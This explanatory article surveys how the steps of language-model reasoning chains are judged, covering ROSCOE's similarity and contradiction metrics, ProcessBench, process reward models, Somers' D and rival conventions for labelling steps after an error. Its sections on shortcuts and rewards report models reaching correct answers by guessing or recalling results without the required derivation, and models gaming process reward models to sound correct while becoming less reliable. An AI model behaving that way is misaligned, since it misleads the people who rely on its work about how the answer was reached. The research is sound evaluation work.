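# Metrics and benchmarks for judging the steps of a reasoning chain

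## What a reasoning chain is and why its steps are judged

A reasoning chain is the sequence of steps that a language model writes between a problem and its final answer. Models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write these chains mainly because working through a problem in text improves their answers. A person or another program can also read the steps and check whether they are correct. Researchers have built metrics to score the steps and benchmarks to test how well a scorer finds the faulty ones.

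### Chains, steps and answers

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into three consecutive parts: the query, the chain and the answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that come with the question. The answer appears either in a marked format or inside a closing sentence. A step is one unit of the chain that a judge assesses by itself, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Simple rules often set the boundaries, such as starting a new step at every blank line. Models lay out their text differently, so the same rule can cut one model's chains into long steps and another's into short ones, and some researchers ask a language model to do the splitting instead. The way a chain is split affects scores, because a judge that examines twenty short steps has more chances of a false alarm than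 one that examines the same text as five long steps.

Judging a chain by its answer and judging it by its steps can give opposite results. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 15, and a model is asked how many remain. The model writes that 4 × 6 = 26, then that 26 − 15 = 9, and answers 9. Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right because the second mistake cancels the first. This chain would get full marks if only its answer were graded, but would fail at the first step if its steps were checked.

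Most tests of reasoning check the final answer against an answer key, which is easy to do and leaves little to dispute. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object that final-answer accuracy gives researchers almost no way to find out why a model succeeded or failed on a particular problem. The model may have recalled the answer from its training data. A chain can also contain an error and still reach the correct answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied texts, this happened in 49.5% of the chains that had at least one step unfaithful to the text. In some of these chains, the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to be true. In others, it identified a mistake and adjusted its conclusion later in the chain.

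A written reasoning chain may not reflect the computation that produced the model's answer, so metrics and benchmarks that judge its steps assess only the written argument.

### Shortcuts behind correct answers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for what they call solution hacking, where a model gives the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a guess, a search or a remembered result instead of the derivation that the problem is meant to test. One model, for example, had to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It asserted a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038, but gave no argument that a longer tour was impossible.

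Whether a solution is a shortcut depends partly on a judgement about what the problem is for, so some cases are debatable. Trying out candidates is legitimate where that is the accepted method and the solution rules out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count as a shortcut one solution to a problem that asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. The match proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation, but the model never used the number theory that the problem was supposed to elicit.

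The problems came from science contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the solutions by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer. When one of the three had written the solution, only the other two judged it, and both had to agree before it counted as a shortcut. To calibrate the panel, experts with doctorates in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing how an earlier automatic screen had classified them.

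The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, which served as a control, compared with 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. Counting only the strongest current version of each model family lowers the last two rates to 16.1% and 26.3%. Among answers that ordinary scoring marks as correct, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older, weaker model that Ren and colleagues included for comparison. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, at 48.1%, which would fall to 38.0% if its shortcut solutions received no credit.

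The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, where a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their published shortcut rates as lower bounds, because misses outnumbered false alarms in the labelled sample (40 against 32). At those error rates, though, the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever the true rate was below roughly 30%, as it may well be for several of the eleven models. However, the labelled sample contained a larger share of suspicious solutions than the full collection, which probably makes the false-alarm rate look too high. When Ren and colleagues corrected for this sampling with an earlier single-model judge, their estimates rose in all three subjects. It seems safest to assume that the published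 rates could be too high or too low.

A second experiment supports the main finding. Ren and colleagues told the three panel models to derive their answers properly or abstain. Under the strictest wording of this instruction, reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstentions rose from none to 22.5%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed, that share should have risen.

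Checking steps for errors does not solve this problem, because a numerical search can be free of errors and still bypass what the problem tests. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correct solutions, it passed every step in 14.7% of the shortcuts and reported an error in 53.0% of the solutions that the audit had found clean.

A false step does not always undermine the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of those. In the other 22, the error was in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation that the answer did not depend on. A program that only compared answers with the key would have done well on this collection,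 with a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes). But it would have missed all 24 solutions that had a correct answer and a false step. The case for judging steps is therefore strongest when the answer is right, when no answer key exists, or when someone needs to know which step went wrong.

### What metrics and benchmarks each score

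A metric, such as ROSCOE or ReCEval, scores a chain or each of its steps. A benchmark, such as ProcessBench or PRMBench, scores a judge, which may be a metric or a language model, using chains whose errors are already known. Either experts have marked the errors, or the benchmark's makers have inserted an error into a correct chain to produce a perturbed chain. Inserted errors are easy to produce in bulk, but Yeadon and colleagues caution that they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A model that scores high on ProcessBench is good at finding mistakes in chains it is given, but it may still make many mistakes in its own chains.

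Some metrics compare the chain with a worked solution. Others are reference-free, meaning they use only the problem and the chain. Most of the metrics in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) are reference-free, because worked solutions seldom exist for the problems on which people most want to check a model.

Reference-free metrics of this early type use two tools. The first is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network computes for a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists, treated as vectors, by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A step that resembles no sentence in the problem may be irrelevant or invented. But resemblance is a weak test of truth, because two sentences can contradict each other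 in nearly the same words. The second tool is therefore an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it.

More recent judges are mostly language models. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to give each step a score or a right/wrong label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a PRM's output as q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁…zₜ), the estimated probability that step t is correct given the problem x and the chain through that step. A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a chain step by step. Depending on the prompt, it may return a verdict on the whole chain, the position of the first error, or a verdict on one step at a time.

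Step scores are also used to select answers and train models. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N answers to the same problem and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many chains, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may depend only on the final answer, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as a single coarse signal for a long chain, or a PRM may reward each step. *VeriGate* (2026), a study of how to combine the two, explains that answer rewards are hard to cheat if the answer checker is trustworthy, but give no direct information about which steps helped. Step rewards provide that information, but they come from a trained model that can be biased or badly calibrated.

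That second weakness allows reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. If a PRM gives higher scores to steps that merely look plausible, a model trained against it may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Somers' D

To validate a metric, researchers need a number for how well its scores separate flawed chains from sound ones. Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. When each chain carries a simple label, sound or flawed, the calculation is short. Take every possible pair of one sound and one flawed chain. A pair is right if the sound chain has the higher score and wrong if the flawed one does. Then:

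D = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all such pairs

Suppose a metric gives three sound chains the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two flawed chains the scores 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs:

| Sound chain | Against the flawed chain at 0.7 | Against the flawed chain at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right |
| 0.8 | right | right |
| 0.6 | wrong | right |

The metric ranks five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so D = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A metric that ranked every pair correctly would have a D of 1, and one that scored chains at random would have a D near 0. A negative value means flawed chains tend to score higher than sound ones.

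*Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics* (Newson, 2002) gives the same quantity as a difference between two probabilities. If one sound and one flawed chain are drawn at random, D is the probability that the sound one scores higher minus the probability that the flawed one does. D is therefore related to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a familiar measure for evaluating classifiers. Without ties, the AUC is the share of right pairs, here 5/6 or 0.83, and D = 2 × AUC − 1. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator of D but still counts in the denominator. The relation still holds if the AUC counts each tie as half a right pair, as it does in the formulas in SAS's *The SURVEYLOGISTIC Procedure*, a statistical software manual.

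Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D over the more familiar Kendall's tau because a two-valued label produces many ties. The five chains in the example form ten pairs, and in four of these both chains have the same label. The simplest form of Kendall's tau divides by all ten pairs, so even a perfect ranking could score no higher than 0.6.

D depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.67 if the metric halved every score. A high D therefore does not provide a cut-off below which a chain should count as flawed. D can also be very uncertain in a small sample. In Newson's example, two lecturers mark the same 17 exam scripts, and a Kendall's tau of 0.35 between their marks has a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.69.

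### What to ask of an instrument

The choice among these metrics and benchmarks should start with what each one measures. A similarity score, a contradiction check and a search for the first error respond to different faults. The audit of shortcuts also shows that a solution can pass a check for errors and still lack the derivation its reader wanted.

How well the instrument agrees with experts depends on how well experts agree with one another. In a pilot for the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

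A final question is how easily the score can rise without any improvement in the reasoning. A metric that agrees well with experts on ordinary chains may stop doing so once a system uses its scores to select chains or to train, because the system then favors chains that score high, even if their reasoning is no better.

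## Deciding what counts as a good step

Two careful readers can label the steps of the same chain differently. One may check whether each step is correct, while the other checks whether it helps solve the problem. They may also split the text into steps at different places, or disagree about whether to accept a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number. Anyone who builds or uses a step judge has to settle these points before scoring.

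A small problem shows how much depends on them. Twelve boxes hold 8 pens each. Fifteen of the pens are broken, and a shop sells the rest at 2 each. What is its income? The right answer is 162, because 81 pens are left to sell. A model writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 96.
2. Pens are usually plastic.
3. 96 − 15 = 71.
4. 71 × 2 = 142.
5. The income is 142.

The only miscalculation is in step 3.

### Factuality, validity and coherence

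In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria researchers have used into four groups: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step can fail several at once.

Factuality means that reliable sources support the information in a step. In the narrow sense, called groundedness, the source is the problem itself, including any documents supplied with it. For a mathematics problem, this mostly means using the right numbers and conditions, so 12 × 9 would be ungrounded here. The broader sense also covers facts the model learned in training. Step 2 is true but has no basis in the problem, so it is factual only in the broader sense.

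A step is valid if it has no logical errors. In work on factual and commonsense questions, researchers usually define validity by entailment. Some require a step to follow from the earlier ones, while others only require that it not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, validity more often means that the calculation or inference is correct. Step 2 doesn't follow from anything before it, but it also doesn't contradict anything or contain a calculation, so it is invalid only under the strictest of these definitions. Step 4 is valid under all of them because 71 × 2 is 142, even though the 71 itself is wrong.

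A step is coherent if the earlier text supplies what it needs. All five steps pass. If the model had written step 4 before step 3, no earlier text would have supplied the number 71, so the step would have been incoherent even though its arithmetic was right. Coherence is hard to label consistently because people disagree about what a writer may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier give an example from a collection of science explanations, the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. Annotators for one dataset marked it as necessary, and annotators for another did not. This is partly why few evaluators or datasets cover coherence.

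### Two readings of utility

Utility is whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer, which researchers measure in two ways.

The narrower measure, progress, is whether the step belongs to a correct solution. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate it with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24, so making 12 from 5 and 7 counts as progress. This works well when the judge knows every solution, but most problems have more than one. A solver could price all 96 pens at 192 and then subtract 30 for the broken ones. A judge that compared this chain only with the solution that goes through 81 would count 96 × 2 = 192 as useless.

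The broader measure is the step's value, meaning the probability of reaching the right answer from that point in the chain. A program estimates it by having a model continue the chain many times from just after the step and recording how many continuations end in the right answer (or, in some versions, whether any does). This requires only the correct final answer, not a worked solution or human labels, so it is easy to do on a large scale.

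Suppose a model continues the pen chain ten times from the end of each step. Nine continuations might reach 162 after step 1, and nine again after step 2, because the remark about plastic does no harm. After step 3, only two reach it, because the model usually fails to notice the mistake. One does after step 4 and none after step 5. Step 2 therefore has a high value although it makes no progress. A judge could instead score the change in value at each step, which would give step 2 a zero and step 3 the largest penalty. Both scores depend partly on the model that writes the continuations, because a stronger model would correct more mistakes.

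Informativeness is narrower than utility, because an informative step must add something new as well as help. If the model had followed step 1 with "So there are 96 pens in all", the extra sentence would be true, valid and consistent with the correct solution, and the chain's chance of success would stay high, but the sentence would add nothing new. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores steps for validity and redundancy, and the redundancy score catches this kind of repetition.

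### How the properties come apart

The table below applies each property to the pen chain, using groundedness for factuality and the invented counts above for value.

| Step | Grounded | Valid | Coherent | Makes progress | Continuations that reach 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Pens are usually plastic | no, but true | yes, unless it must follow from earlier text | yes | no | 9 of 10 |
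| 3. 96 − 15 = 71 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 10 |
| 4. 71 × 2 = 142 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 of 10 |
| 5. The income is 142 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 of 10 |

No two columns give the same verdicts. Some entries are also debatable. Steps 3 to 5 count as grounded because they do not misquote the problem, but a reader who required every statement to be true of the shop would reject step 5. Another reader might give step 4 credit for progress because multiplying by the price is the right operation.

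The difference between validity and utility has mattered most in practice. Labelling steps for validity usually takes expensive human work, so researchers proposed training process reward models on utility instead. This assumes that useful steps are mostly valid. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the assumption fails mainly because models often write a logically wrong step and still reach the correct answer. Such a step can get a high value from the continuations sampled after it. Training on both properties seems to work better. One classifier in the survey was trained on labels that counted a step as good only if a critic model rated it valid and sampled continuations indicated it was useful. It did substantially better than classifiers trained on either property alone.

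In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that process reward models (PRMs) measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. This criticism is fair for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, but not for those trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled steps for correctness. Similar scores from two PRMs can therefore mean different things, and a user needs to know where the training labels came from to interpret them.

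The survey's four names are not standard. ROSCOE has its own list of error types, and PRMBench has its own categories. Some qualities also belong to the chain as a whole. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assesses efficiency and effectiveness separately for single steps and for the overall structure. If a chain checks the same result six times, each check may be valid and coherent, but the repetition is visible only when the checks are read together.

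### Where one step ends and the next begins

Blank lines divide chains from different models unevenly. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the resulting pieces too inconsistent for their annotators, and some were not complete thoughts. They therefore replaced every line break with a space and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the content. The model changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues removed those in which the final answer had changed. This check can miss a change in the middle of a chain, but that did little harm here because the experts labelled the text after the model had divided it. The risk is greater for someone who re-divides chains that already have labels, or who wants to judge a model on exactly what it wrote. If the dividing model corrected 71 to 81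 in step 3 of the pen chain, for example, the chain would lose its only miscalculation. Comparing the two versions with all white space removed would reveal any such change.

Zhang and colleagues split chains without rewriting them. They also start from blank lines, but found that models often use these for layout, for instance to set off part of a formula, so splitting at every one produces far too many steps. So they counted the first words of the pieces in a large collection of chains and picked out by hand the frequent ones that usually signal a new step, such as "so" and "but". They join any piece that does not begin with one of these words to the piece before it. The useful words vary between families of models. "Therefore" is common in chains from Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled models but less so in those from GPT-OSS, where steps often begin with "need". The method takes little computation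 and leaves the text intact, but someone would have to check the word list against each new family. It also depends on how a chain is worded. None of the five lines about pens begins with a signal word, so the rule would probably merge them into a single step.

How a chain is divided into steps affects the labels. If steps 3 and 4 were one step, that step would be wrong, and nobody would have to decide how to label a correct multiplication of a wrong number. If steps 1 and 2 were one step, the remark about plastic would be hidden inside a useful calculation. If the whole chain were one step, a judge could report that it contains an error but not where. Dividing the chain more finely locates errors more precisely, but it also produces fragments that nobody can judge in isolation.

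Zhang and colleagues show which earlier steps each step uses, which a plain list does not, by turning the chain into a directed acyclic graph. Each step is a point, and arrows run from earlier steps to the later ones that depend on them. They build the graph by going through the chain in order and asking a language model which earlier steps each new one depends on. To keep the prompt short, they offer the model only the steps on the current line of thought and the last step of each other branch. This could miss some links, though they report that it is accurate enough in practice. The graph can show one step continuing another, a line of thought splitting into several, and several lines merging. In the pen chain, steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 form a line, and nothing depends on step 2.

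### Labels after the first error

Steps 4 and 5 of the pen chain are carried-forward errors, meaning they follow validly from an earlier wrong step. There are three common ways to label them.

One convention is to stop at the first error. In ProcessBench, the label is the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct, so the pen chain would be labeled 2. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correctness of later steps is debatable. If a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the steps after it may follow every rule of algebra and still use the wrong value. Stopping at the first error avoids this dispute and saves annotators' time, but it leaves later mistakes unrecorded, such as the second miscalculation in the chain about the baker's rolls.

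Another option is to mark every step that depends on an error as wrong. Pandit and colleagues do this in Hard2Verify, following mathematics competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks. The argument for this rule is strongest for proofs, because a lemma derived from a false lemma has not been proved, even if the derivation is valid. Later steps that don't depend on the error can still be correct, so the remark about plastic would count as correct even if it came after step 3. However, one early error can cause a long run of steps to be labelled wrong. A judge that finds the error and then rejects everything after it will score well on such a chain, even if it cannot assess the later steps.

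The third convention is to excuse carried-forward errors, or at least to label them separately. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates native errors, which are mistakes made in the step itself, from carried-forward errors, which it calls accumulation errors. This convention is the most helpful for someone repairing a chain, because it shows that the reasoning went wrong only in step 3 and that steps 4 and 5 just need new numbers. It also avoids penalising a model for multiplying correctly, which could matter if the labels are used in training.

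Separate labels require knowing what each step rests on. Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it, so that removing any one of them would make verification impossible. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model identifies the premises of each step.
2. A language model checks the step for mathematical errors on its own, and for logical consistency against its premises.
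3. A program follows the links between steps and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed these checks but has an incorrect premise.

An accumulation error must itself count as an incorrect premise, or step 5 would pass because the multiplication in step 4 is right.

Missing a premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, since it can make a step impossible to verify. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in chains for grade-school problems and 90% in chains for harder competition problems. Checking each step against only its premises, instead of the whole preceding chain, raised accuracy in identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this gain to removing irrelevant text, which is known to distract language models.

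Applied to validity, with step 2 allowed to pass, the conventions give these labels:

| Step | Stop at the first error | Mark dependent steps wrong | Label carried-forward errors separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Pens are usually plastic | correct | correct | correct |
| 3. 96 − 15 = 71 | first error | wrong | native error |
| 4. 71 × 2 = 142 | no label | wrong | carried forward |
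| 5. The income is 142 | no label | wrong | carried forward |

Suppose step 3 of a five-step chain contains an error, and steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from its result. The share of correct steps is 40% if steps that depend on an error count as wrong, and 80% if they count as correct. A judge that accepts step 4 is wrong under the first convention and right under the second, so accuracy figures from benchmarks with different conventions are not directly comparable.

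The choice of property can also change which step counts as the first error. If every step had to make progress, step 2 would be the first failure, and an annotator who stopped there would never reach the miscalculation. For groundedness, only step 2 fails and nothing depends on it, so the last two conventions would give the same result. For coherence, no step fails, so there is no error to carry forward.

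Steps are harder to label when a model corrects itself. Suppose the model had added "Wait, 96 − 15 is 81" after step 3 and gone on to answer 162. An annotator who stops at the first error would still record step 3, giving the chain the same label as one that never recovered. Lee and Hockenmaier raise a similar objection to judges that give each step a single score, which cannot distinguish a mistake the model later fixes from one it leaves in place. Premise links handle this case better because they would show that the multiplication uses 81 instead of 71. Step 3 would remain a native error, but no later step would inherit the mistake.

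## Scoring a chain with similarity and contradiction checks: ROSCOE

ROSCOE is a set of 18 automatic metrics that Meta AI released in December 2022. The metrics measure how closely the steps resemble the problem and one another, how likely they are to contradict something, and how natural they sound. Each metric scores the whole chain from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, rather than labeling steps as right or wrong.

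### Nine types of error

Golovneva and colleagues first read chains from GPT-3 and other models of the time and sorted the mistakes into nine types. The examples here come from the pen problem, in which 12 boxes hold 8 pens each, 15 pens are broken, and a shop sells the rest for 2 each.

| Error type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | faulty or unnatural wording | "The shop sell rest pens." |
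| Factuality | a detail does not match the problem | "Each box holds 9 pens." |
| Hallucination | information that is not in the problem and is irrelevant or wrong | "The shop also sells pencils." |
| Redundancy | information the answer does not need, even if true | "There are more boxes than pens in a box." |
| Repetition | a restatement of an earlier step | "So there are 96 pens in all." |
| Missing step | the chain lacks something the answer needs | pricing all 96 pens and stopping there |
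| Coherency | steps that contradict each other or do not connect | "81 pens are left", then "90 pens are left" |
| Commonsense | a mistake about general knowledge | "Income is what the shop pays for the pens." |
| Arithmetic | a miscalculation | 96 − 15 = 71 |

The error types overlap. For example, "Pens are usually plastic" fits the definitions of both redundancy and hallucination. The arithmetic type is narrow, because the experts who later labelled chains with these types judged each calculation in isolation. They would pass 71 × 2 = 142 even if the problem called for a different calculation.

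The 18 metrics form four families, which do not match the nine types one to one. Seven of the metrics need a worked solution to compare with.

| Family | No worked solution needed | Worked solution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Faithfulness-Step, Faithfulness-Token, Info-Step, Repetition-Token | Hallucination, Redundancy, Semantic Coverage-Step, Reasoning Alignment, Commonsense, Missing Step |
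| Semantic similarity | Info-Chain, Repetition-Step | Semantic Coverage-Chain |
| Logical inference | Self-Consistency, Source-Consistency | none |
| Language coherence | Perplexity-Chain, Perplexity-Step, Grammar | none |

The Hallucination, Redundancy, Commonsense and Missing Step metrics are all in the right-hand column and need a worked solution. Missing Step, for example, finds the step in the worked solution with the weakest match in the chain. A user without a worked solution has to rely on the 11 metrics outside that column, none of which checks arithmetic directly.

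### Alignment with the problem

The alignment family compares sentence embeddings. For each step hᵢ, a program finds the problem sentence sⱼ with the highest cosine similarity and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

alignment of hᵢ = (1 + max over j of cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)) / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the average alignment over all N steps:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) × sum of the alignments of h₁ … h_N

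Info-Step also works in the opposite direction. It takes each of the T problem sentences, finds the step that matches it best, and averages those alignments too, so that a chain loses marks for ignoring part of the problem:

Info-Step = (average alignment of the T sentences with the chain + Faithfulness-Step) / 2

The pen problem has three sentences, about the boxes, the broken pens and price, and the income. The cosines below are invented for illustration.

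| Step | Boxes | Broken pens and price | Income | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2. Pens are usually plastic | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3. 96 − 15 = 71 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4. 71 × 2 = 142 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5. The income is 142 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Faithfulness-Step is the average of the last column, 0.78. For Info-Step, the highest cosines in the three sentence columns are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80, which give alignments of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90 and an average of 0.82. Info-Step is therefore (0.82 + 0.78)/2 = 0.80. The useless remark about plastic aligns better than the multiplication in step 4. This could easily happen, because only the remark mentions pens.

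Now suppose the model had subtracted correctly and written 96 − 15 = 81. The two versions of step 3 differ by one character, and both are about taking 15 from 96. Their embeddings are probably close, because computing an embedding doesn't involve doing the subtraction. The problem contains neither 71 nor 81, so it doesn't help distinguish them either. The cosine might rise from 0.50 to 0.52, which would raise Faithfulness-Step from 0.780 to 0.782. A change in one step's best cosine changes the score by that amount divided by 2N, so a single error has less effect in a longer chain. Golovneva and colleagues report that without a fixed random seed, their embedding-based scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, which is five times the difference in this example.

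### Repetition, contradiction and fluency

Repetition-Token compares each step with every earlier step, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). For each pair of steps, it averages how well the tokens of the later step align with those of the earlier one, and the most similar pair determines the score:

Repetition-Token = 1 − max over pairs j < i of (average alignment of the tokens of hᵢ with hⱼ)

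Repetition-Step instead uses one embedding per step and equals (1 − highest cosine between two steps)/2, so a chain that repeats a step exactly scores 0. Different steps with similar wording can cause false alarms. One correct solution about potted plants scored 0.001 because nearly every sentence counted plants in the same pattern.

Info-Chain, the other reference-free metric in the similarity family, embeds the whole chain as one text and the whole problem as another, then computes (1 + cosine)/2, where cosine is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

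The logical inference family uses an entailment model to estimate p(a, b), the probability that two sentences contradict each other. Self-Consistency looks for a contradiction between steps, and Source-Consistency for one between a step and a sentence of the problem:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max over pairs j < i of p(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Source-Consistency = 1 − max over all i and j of p(hᵢ, sⱼ)

Taking the maximum reflects the idea that one contradiction is enough to invalidate an argument. But a check on pairs can miss a conflict among three statements. For example, "There are 96 pens", "15 are broken" and "71 are left" cannot all be true, although any two can be.

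The maximum also makes long chains look worse because they contain more pairs of steps: five steps form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. If the entailment model wrongly labeled 1% of pairs as contradictions, with errors independent across pairs, about 10% of sound five-step chains would contain at least one false alarm, compared with 85% of sound twenty-step chains.

The language coherence metrics score only the writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts a text, and ROSCOE inverts it so that a higher score means more predictable text. Grammar is the average probability a classifier assigns to a step being grammatically acceptable. The classifier can miss errors, as when it gave 0.982 to a solution from which Golovneva and colleagues had deleted the verb "find".

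### Training the embedding on damaged chains

General embeddings are not made to detect reasoning errors, so Golovneva and colleagues trained SimCSE, an existing sentence-embedding model, further for this purpose. They collected seven datasets with human-written solutions. Each training example consisted of a problem, its correct chain and a perturbed copy of that chain. Training raised the cosine similarity between the problem and the correct chain and lowered it between the problem and the perturbed chain.

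They made the damaged copies with twelve rules. Eight apply to any text:

- repeat a step
- remove a step
- shuffle all the steps
- swap steps
- negate a step
- insert a random step from another chain
- introduce a grammar error
- replace a named entity

The other four apply to mathematics: replace one number, replace one operation, shuffle all the numbers, or shuffle all the operations.

The tests applied the same rules to held-out problems from six of the seven datasets, so the embedding had already been trained on these kinds of damage, though not on these problems. This matters most for Info-Chain, because its formula rescales the cosine that the training adjusted. With the fine-tuned embedding, Info-Chain is close to a trained detector of these twelve kinds of damage. ROSCOE can compute these metrics without a worked solution, but training this embedding required many.

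### Results on perturbed chains

To test the metrics, Golovneva and colleagues damaged half of the chains and used Somers' D to measure how well each metric separated the damaged chains from the intact ones. They compared ROSCOE with general text metrics such as ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Like ROSCOE, these baselines used only the problem and the chain as input. The table shows the best baseline and ROSCOE's two embedding-based families, both using the fine-tuned embedding.

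| Dataset | Type of reasoning | Best baseline | Semantic alignment | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | deduction from science facts | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AQUA | algebra word problems | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ProofWriter | deduction from stated rules | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| EQASC | explanations of everyday facts | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
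| ASDIV | one-equation word problems | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Golovneva and colleagues obtained each of these high figures by taking the best D that any metric in the family achieved on any of the rules for that dataset. The 0.94 on MATH comes from Repetition-Token on chains with a repeated step. The perfect scores on EQASC also come from repeated steps, which are easy to find there because the facts in an explanation have little in common.

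The results for single rules on MATH are much less even. Here "general" means all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence embedding without the extra training.

| Damage to the chain | Faithfulness-Step, general | Faithfulness-Step, fine-tuned | Info-Chain, general | Info-Chain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Insert a step from another chain | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
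| Remove a step | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Swap steps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Negate a step | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Replace one number | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Replace one operation | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

A D of 0.06 means that, with the general embedding, Faithfulness-Step ranks a chain with a wrong number, as in the case of 71 and 81, below an intact one in about 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Fine-tuning raises that to about 69%, and Info-Chain reaches 85%. Fine-tuning did not improve the repetition metrics, which already worked well with general embeddings.

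The effect of fine-tuning is clearest on ASDIV, where each solution is a single equation, so there are no repeated steps to raise the maximum. The alignment family scored 0.88 with the fine-tuned embedding, compared with 0.20 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 with the original SimCSE. Even the 0.52 overstates how well the original SimCSE did, because it comes from one metric on equations with shuffled operations. When one number was wrong, Info-Step scored 0.20 and 0.28 with the two general embeddings and 0.67 after fine-tuning.

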